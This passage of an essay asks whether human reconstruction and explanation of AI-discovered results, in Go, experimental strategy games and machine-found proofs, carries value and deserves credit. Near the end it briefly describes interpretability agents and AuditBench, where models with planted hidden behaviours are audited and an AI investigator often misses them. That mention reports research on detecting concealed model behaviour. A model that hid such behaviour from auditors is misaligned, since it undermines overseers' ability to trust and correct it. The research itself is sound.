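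The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Leela Zero also gave players an unlimited supply of strong moves to copy and an opponent they could play as often as they liked. Its analysis consisted of possible continuations with estimates of who would win, so players had to work out the reasons themselves. They still had more information than someone with only AlphaGo's games. Similarly, the basket-makers who knew how much rice each basket had carried had more information than people who could only look at the reeds and clay.

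### A strategy that one person in 600 found

Nobody can rerun the history of Go without AlphaGo, so Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, created small populations with and without machines. The 1,155 participants played a game in which they made ten moves through a network of nodes, gaining or losing points with each move. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach moves worth 400 points each. The researchers expected people to miss this strategy because people usually dislike losses.

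Each population had five generations of eight players. In half of the 30 populations, three players in the first generation were machines that had taught themselves by practising on 1,000 networks, while the people in that generation had time to practise on six. Everyone in later generations saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, watched that player's moves and repeated them. They didn't know whether they had picked a person or a machine. Every network was different, so memorising a route didn't help on the next one.

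Only one of the 600 people in the populations without machines found the best strategy, and four others then learned it. In the populations with machines, people learned it readily. Nine of these 15 populations kept it in every generation, although the machines played only in the first, and the other six lost it. In the generation that could learn from the machines directly, people scored 405 points more on average than people in the populations without machines. In the last generation, the difference was still about 229 points.

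The researchers also asked players to describe their approach in writing but did not show these descriptions to later players, so everyone had to work out the strategy from the moves alone. About 30% to 50% of people in each generation of the populations with machines mentioned accepting losses on purpose. That is good evidence that many people reconstructed the principle and didn't just imitate a pattern. Some of the others may have understood it without writing it down, but we can't tell how many.

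In the one population where a person had discovered the strategy, four of the eight people in the next generation described it. That proportion is similar to the one among people whose strategy came from a machine, but the sample is small. Almost nobody discovered the strategy, so we can't tell from the experiment whether discoverers understand it better. The experiment does show that an idea can be quite easy to learn even when it is very hard to find.

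Brinkmann and colleagues think a machine's discovery will last among people if it is hard for them to find, easy to learn and visibly better than what they did before. The strategy in their study fits in one sentence, which makes it easier to learn. They contrast it with AlphaFold, whose success has not yet given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold. The ideas that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero seem to fall between the two, because the grandmasters could sometimes use them without being able to state them.

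### How far the results apply to research

None of these experiments found that people who discovered an idea understood it better than people who learned it from someone or something else. They therefore give little support to the objection's third claim, if it means that discovery generally brings better understanding. People did learn less from an object alone than from a good teacher, especially with flint, where the finished flake shows very little of the skill that made it. They did about as well learning from objects as from their own attempts when they could see how the object was put together, try making their own version and test it.

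A perfect comparison of reconstruction and discovery may be impossible, because researchers can choose who gets a lesson or a finished basket but not who makes a discovery. People who make discoveries are likely to be unusually able or persistent, and would probably have understood the idea well however they came across it.

Short experiments can also mislead in both directions. Five minutes is very little time to learn from a flint flake, so the results may underestimate what a patient archaeologist could do with one. It is also very little time to discover anything, so the results may underestimate what people can do alone. Most of the experiments measured how well people performed, which, as the wheel shows, can be a poor guide to what they understand.

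Explaining the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was more like making baskets, because the mathematicians could see all of it, try changes and check whether each new version worked. They also had years of training, which the students in Lille lacked. Research on neural networks can be more like adjusting the wheel. Researchers can run far more than five trials, but they may learn no more from a change that improves a network's answers than the students learned from making the wheel faster.

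Science also depends on people finding the next idea, and most of these experiments ended before anyone could test whether participants could do that. The Go research comes closest because it followed professionals for years, and their new moves improved most. But Go players learn who won within hours, whereas a researcher who misunderstands a neural network may not discover the mistake for years.

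## Is the work derivative, and should that lower its value?

Someone who works out a machine's idea may understand it as well as if she had found it herself, but critics can still call her work derivative and value it less. In copyright law, "derivative" is only a description. A translation of a novel is a derivative work, and under American law the translator has rights in what she added but not in the plot. Reconstruction is nearly always derivative in this sense, because it starts from something that another mind or system produced. Its value depends instead on what the interpreter adds and whether anyone needs it.

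### Credit for being first

Scientists normally credit a discovery to whoever made it first, a custom known as the priority rule. In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton asked why otherwise dignified and reserved scientists fought so fiercely over who came first. Rubin and Schneider's *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* explains that he thought scientists saw a discovery as a kind of property belonging to the first person to produce it. The owner's reward is prestige, such as a Nobel Prize or a theorem named after them.

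Under the priority rule, only the first person to make a discovery gets credit, so someone who interprets another mind's discovery gets none. The rule seems harsh even when two teams are pursuing the same discovery, since the team that finishes a week late may have worked just as well. The philosopher Michael Strevens defended it in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). On his account, scientists earn credit only for what they achieve, however hard they worked, and only the first discovery counts as an achievement. He argues that this benefits society by spreading researchers efficiently across different lines of research.

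For example, suppose ten equally good scientists want to solve a problem, and exactly one of two methods will work. The first has a 75% chance of being the right one, and the second 25%. Everyone who uses the right method is equally likely to finish first and take all the credit. If all ten use the first method, each has a 7.5% chance of the credit. One who switches to the second method has a 25% chance, because she has no competitors there. The next to switch has a 12.5% chance. A third would have only 8.3%, less than the 9.4% she has if she stays. So eight people work on the first method and two on the second, and the problem gets solved whichever method is right. If scientists earned credit for effort instead, nobody would gain by choosing the neglected method.

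Strevens thinks the priority rule works especially well where a second success brings society little extra benefit. A second team that finds the same vaccine protects nobody new. But although the machine's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis gave people a theorem, a good explanation of that proof would give them something they still don't have. So Strevens's defence of the rule gives no reason to apply it to interpreters.

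Scientists don't follow the rule strictly even in ordinary races. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* examines races in structural biology, where a public archive of protein structures shows who lost. The losing teams were less likely to publish in top journals but received only 21% fewer citations.

People who explain an idea well sometimes get more credit than the person who had it first. Thomas Schelling is famous for his checkerboard model of segregation, but James Sakoda had developed a more general model in his doctoral work twenty years earlier and published it one issue before Schelling in the same journal. Rubin and Schneider think a major reason for Schelling's fame is the accessible book he later wrote, whose readers could try the model on a table.

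Sakoda deserved more credit, which makes this example slightly uncomfortable. Rubin and Schneider argue that scientists credit a discovery to whoever they first hear of in connection with it. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof about quantum mechanics, and hardly anyone noticed. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964 and became known for it. Using a simple model, Rubin and Schneider show that people from poorly connected groups can lose credit this way even when they are just as skilled and nobody is biased against them. If explaining becomes the main way to earn credit, well-known explainers may also get more than their share.

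### When proofs are plentiful

The priority rule makes most sense when answers are scarce. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, asks what mathematicians should value if AI makes them common. He starts with the obvious goal of solving as many open problems as possible, and adds to it each time he sees how it could go wrong. He ends up with five stages:

| Stage | What happens | What goes wrong without it |
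|---|---|---|
| Generation | A person or machine produces a proof | The problem stays open |
| Verification | People or programs check it | Wrong proofs pile up |
| Exposition | Someone writes a clear account of it | Nobody understands a correct proof |
| Digestion | Other mathematicians accept it and use its ideas | The field learns little from it |
| Canonicalisation | The result enters textbooks, with the best proof instead of the first | Many applications remain out of reach |

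Tao considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. AI systems depend on it too, because they learned mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries organizing.

In the past, mathematicians could reward the first stage and usually get the others as well, because solving a hard problem often required a new technique, which others then learned, taught and applied. Tao doubts that this will continue, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He describes a test on ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. For seven of them, at least one of four AI systems produced a solution that expert referees passed, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. At those prices, proofs could accumulate faster than people can check, explain or referee them. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to put less emphasis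 on being first and more on digestion.

Tao also suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would call a proof that nobody can explain incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. Three months after he wrote this, Levent Alpöge released the code that proved the Riemann hypothesis. Tao's rule seems reasonable for a journal, whose readers want to learn from its papers. But people could begin to digest that proof only because Alpöge released it before anyone fully understood it. Like De Toffoli and Duede's demand for intelligible proofs, the rule concerns what mathematicians should aim for, not whether they know the theorem.

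In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Gowers gives an example of how credit might change. Person A asks a language model to solve an important open problem. The model succeeds on its first attempt, and a formal proof removes any doubt about the result. Person B studies the solution and explains it so that other mathematicians can learn from it. Gowers thinks Person B should get most of the credit.

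He expects this credit to be more like the gratitude people feel towards the writer of a beautiful textbook than like admiration for talent or speed. A critic could reply that this concedes the point, because mathematicians don't usually rank textbook writers with great discoverers. But *Math after AI*, a 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory, points out that Euclid and al-Khwarizmi are famous less for new discoveries than for organising known results.

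Person B would still deserve credit if a machine hadn't found the proof first. If Person A had found it alone and written it up badly, Person B would have done the same useful work, but Person A would have deserved a lot of credit too.

### Who is the author of a machine's proof?

Many mathematicians don't want to give the machine credit for the first stage. A working group wrote in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". The group argued that AI may hide the human labour behind a result but doesn't replace it. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 3,300 people signed it within about two months.

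Gowers took part in the conference but didn't sign the declaration. He agrees with most of it and is glad it exists, but isn't sure what human authorship would mean for OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. People explained that proof very well, and the model relied on difficult mathematics that people had developed, but nobody has claimed the solution as their own, and he thinks nobody should. If AI systems eventually find problems, solve them and formalise the solutions on their own, he sees nothing left for a human to take credit or responsibility for. He suggests people might get used to theorems without owners, much as they accept that most stars have no name.

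Harris (2026), in *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, defends the declaration, which he helped to write. He argues that authorship is a social convention, so mathematicians have to decide what they want it to mean. He thinks an author must intend to be one. If a pile of blocks fell over and spelled out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody would call the blocks the author. On responsibility, he points out that nobody proposed blaming the tank during the decades courts spent deciding who was liable for the gas leak at Bhopal. Harris also quotes OpenAI, whose position is closer to that of Gowers, as saying that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the result was obtained.

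The declaration is easier to defend on responsibility than on credit. Even when a computer has checked every step of a proof, somebody has to answer for the claim that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. The reviewers of OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, for example, found that the first version of its theorem was slightly too weak. But a person can accept this responsibility without having thought of the proof, so it doesn't follow that a human deserves credit for the idea.

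Denying credit to the interpreter doesn't encourage anyone to make discoveries, whether or not a machine can be an author. If the machine is the author, the interpreter came second to something that doesn't choose its problems for prestige, so Strevens's reason for rewarding the winner doesn't apply to the machine. It may still apply to the company that owns the machine, which gains publicity from being first. If no machine can be an author, there may be no winner at all.

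IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* quotes Fields medalist Peter Scholze, who welcomed the declaration and called human understanding the goal of mathematical research. If he is right, a machine's proof is a means to that goal, and Person B is doing the main work.

### Bronze when steel is available

Critics in Chiang's story think the work is a waste of time, regardless of who gets the credit. They compare it to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could easily get steel tools from Europe.

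The narrator first replies that the comparison would be more apt if humans were competing with metahumans, but they aren't, because everyone lives in an economy of abundance. Unlike most societies that have met a technically superior one, the humans in the story are also in no danger of assimilation or extinction. This shows that they are free to study metahuman science, but it doesn't show that the study is worthwhile. The narrator also seems to have misjudged how competition would affect the case for studying it. People whose rivals had steel would be unwise to work on bronze, but they would have an excellent reason to learn to make steel, because otherwise they would depend on those rivals for it.

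A simpler problem with the comparison is that the scientists in the story are studying the superior product, much as someone might analyze a steel axe in a laboratory. Someone who develops bronze without looking at steel is doing original research on an inferior product. The critics have a good argument against humans who do the equivalent by continuing their old research as if metahumans didn't exist, but the narrator isn't defending that.

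Europeans studied imported steel in this way. In 1819 the English chemist Michael Faraday published an analysis of wootz, a hard steel that people in India had made for centuries. He wrongly attributed its quality to traces of aluminium, but he and the cutler James Stodart tried to imitate it, and their attempts became some of the first systematic experiments on steel alloys. The French assayer Jean-Robert Bréant followed up their work and traced the steel's distinctive pattern to its high carbon content. European cutlers could already buy wootz, but owning it hadn't taught them any of this.

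The narrator next replies that human culture is likely to survive and that science is a vital part of it. This is a good reason to keep a tradition alive, but it would justify smelting bronze just as well. The point about overlooked applications is stronger. Metahumans are so well off that they tend not to notice what worries humans, so interpreters can add to the metahumans' work by finding applications they missed. But the narrator goes too far in saying that the mere possibility of the mind-upgrading therapy is enough to justify the research. A small chance of success might not be worth a lifetime's work, and somebody could ask the metahumans to look for the therapy.

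The critics are right in some cases. Someone who takes a machine apart to learn what its manual clearly explains gains little except practice. Reconstruction is most useful when the makers don't know how their product works, can't explain it or won't tell. People who build neural networks usually don't know how the networks work.

### Answers from outer space

Some people fear that answers from a superior mind would make human inquiry pointless, however useful those answers were. George Wald, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist at Harvard, expressed this fear at a symposium on extraterrestrial life at Boston University in November 1972. In *Life Beyond Earth & the Mind of Man* (Berendzen, 1973), a slightly abridged transcript of the symposium, he says of radio contact with a more advanced civilisation, "I can conceive of no nightmare as terrifying as establishing such communication".

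Wald held that science aims at understanding, not at a longer list of facts, and that people gain dignity from having worked for it. The astronomer Frank Drake had said he would ask aliens how to cure cancer and control nuclear fusion. Wald said he would be proud if people found those answers themselves, but that receiving them passively would leave humanity attached to the aliens "as by an umbilical cord". He wondered what people would do when everything they were proud of turned out to be far inferior to what others knew.

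The other speakers were less worried. Richard Berendzen, the astronomer who chaired the meeting, said that a cancer patient wouldn't care whether the cure came from Boston or from a distant star. Carl Sagan recalled that as a student he wasn't dismayed to open textbooks full of other people's discoveries. Sagan's answer is weaker than it sounds, because a student can expect to reach the end of the textbooks and find something new, whereas Wald was imagining textbooks with no end.

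The best reply came from the physicist Philip Morrison, who expected a message so long and strange that people would have to interpret it, debate it and test whether it was true. He compared it to the roughly 10,000 books that survive from ancient Greece. Nobody can ask a Greek author what he meant, and very few people read the books, but they have influenced European thought for centuries. On this view, the recipients of a message would be actively doing the kind of work that Chiang later described.

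Wald answered that Morrison was thinking of the few specialists who would read the message. They would have interesting work, good jobs and high status, but Wald was worried about everyone else. This is a fair objection to defending reconstruction on the grounds that interpreters enjoy it. But most people don't make scientific discoveries now, so they would lose less than Wald feared unless they take pride in what other humans discover, as many probably do.

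Wald's fear applies more to AI than to aliens. Morrison and Sagan took comfort from the distances between stars, which would stretch an exchange of greetings over centuries. A language model replies within minutes and can answer in plain English, so its users are much more tempted to accept answers passively.

Gowers has a more practical fear than Wald's. He admits that AI would take a lot of the fun out of mathematics, but doubts that this is a good reason to resist it, since only a tiny fraction of people enjoy that fun. He worries more that mathematical culture could die out. He imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The books and papers would survive, but no one would know what to do with them, and reviving the subject would take decades. AI might have a similar effect within a decade or two if people no longer saw a reason to spend years becoming experts.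 There would be far more mathematics than there is now, but almost all of it would be like the papers that nobody reads today.

Such a loss happened on a small scale in the experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, where six of the 15 populations that learned a strategy from machines later lost it. Mathematicians have books, which those players didn't, but Gowers argues that books aren't enough without people who can read them.

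Reconstruction has value even when it finds nothing new, because a person who works through a machine's proof maintains the skills that she and others will need for the next one. Interpretation alone may not be enough to maintain those skills. Mathematicians have always learned partly by trying to solve problems themselves, which is why Tao wants to tightly restrict AI in the training of young mathematicians.

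*Math after AI* is more optimistic. It argues that people cope with complexity by inventing better abstractions, which is how undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, the product of centuries of work. AI could compress its own discoveries in the same way. It adds that replacing human researchers would be unwise even if machines seemed just as good, because it can take decades to find out whether basic research was useful. In 1940 the English mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a military use for number theory or relativity. Cryptography now depends on number theory, and satellite navigation depends on relativity. These examples show that it is hard to predict which research will be useful, but not that humans have to do it.

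### If machines do the explaining too

Gowers is unsure how long Person B will have a job. Whenever someone suggests a role for humans, he asks why AI couldn't fill it too. He imagines a future chatbot that asks about your tastes and background, then writes the ideal textbook for you. People have already used AI to help explain both the Jacobian counterexample and the Riemann proof.

Tao finds that current AI systems write almost flawless sentences but often explain trivial steps at length and hurry through the new ideas. He expects them to improve, but warns that a proof can also be too smooth. When a human author struggles with a step, the reader can often tell from an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and knows to slow down. Tao's example is a 1991 paper by the Belgian mathematician Jean Bourgain, which he covered with frustrated notes when he was young. By working through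 such papers, he learned how Bourgain thought and came to look forward to reading them. His account may partly reflect survivorship bias, since other readers presumably gave up. An AI tutor could also learn to tell students which steps are hard.

Language models also explain the internals of other networks, for example by writing labels for a sparse autoencoder's features. Researchers can score a label by having a second model read it and predict which new passages will activate the feature.

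More recent systems plan their own experiments. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent supervises two others. One of the two extracts features from a language model and picks out those that mark a particular category of text. The other proposes an explanation of each feature, tests it and revises it.

A score for such an explanation means little unless we know how hard the test was. Suppose a feature is active only for the word "violin", and the first model describes it as "musical instruments". If the test has five passages about violins and five about cookery, the second model gets all ten right, and the description scores 100%. If the researchers add five passages about pianos and trumpets, the second model wrongly predicts that the feature is active for those too, and the score falls to 10 out of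 15, or 67%. Only the harder test shows that the description is too broad. Two copies of the same model might also make the same mistakes, so that one fails to catch the other's.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) discusses further difficulties with agents that explain a network's circuits. Their explanations can vary a lot from one run to the next, and there is often no known right answer. Two correct explanations may also describe the same circuit at different levels of detail. Researchers can compare an agent's explanation with one published by human experts, but the paper warns that apparent agreement can hide deeper problems. For example, the agent might have read the published explanation during training and be repeating it without having worked anything out.

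Researchers can measure accuracy more directly when they have planted the answer themselves. In AuditBench, where they did this, the AI investigator missed the hidden behaviour in about two out of five runs even with its best tool. So in 2026 machines could do a useful share of this work, but their conclusions still needed checking.

### Where the explanations stop

A machine's explanation is also an artefact, and someone may need another explanation to understand it. If a second machine provides one, the same problem could arise again. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed a similar regress in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). You could take a signpost to mean that you should walk in the direction it points or in the opposite one. A note could explain it, but you could misread the note too. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't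 another interpretation, and that people show they have grasped it by what they do in actual cases, such as walking the right way at a signpost.

Anyone who doubts an explanation needs a test that doesn't rely on the explainer. She can check a formal proof by running a program much smaller than the proof. With a neural network, she can change the part the explanation describes and see whether the network behaves as predicted. Neither test depends on who or what wrote the explanation, just as it didn't matter who told the student that 8,051 is 83 × 97.

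This is harder when there are a million explanations in ordinary English and another AI model marks them. Researchers then have to check its marking, but they don't have to read everything. If they carefully test 100 explanations chosen at random and find that 90 are right, they can be about 95% confident that between 83% and 94% of the million are right. They still won't know which ones are wrong, so they would need to test any explanation that something important depends on. They also have to be able to recognise a correct explanation, so some people must keep the skills to do the work themselves.

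Someone trying to understand a result can stop asking for explanations once she can use the one she has in new cases. An explanation helps her get there only if it is easier to grasp than the thing it explains. Terence Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample did this in one step, by replacing three baffling polynomials with the idea of choosing one factor of a cubic. But even the compact edition of the Riemann proof is far too long for anyone to keep in mind. Some results may have no explanation short enough for people to grasp, and further machine explanations won't help with those.

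If machines learn to explain their results better than people can, Person B's work will no longer help other mathematicians much, so this part of the value of interpretation may be temporary. But a mathematician who reads the machine's perfect textbook will still have to work through the examples herself.
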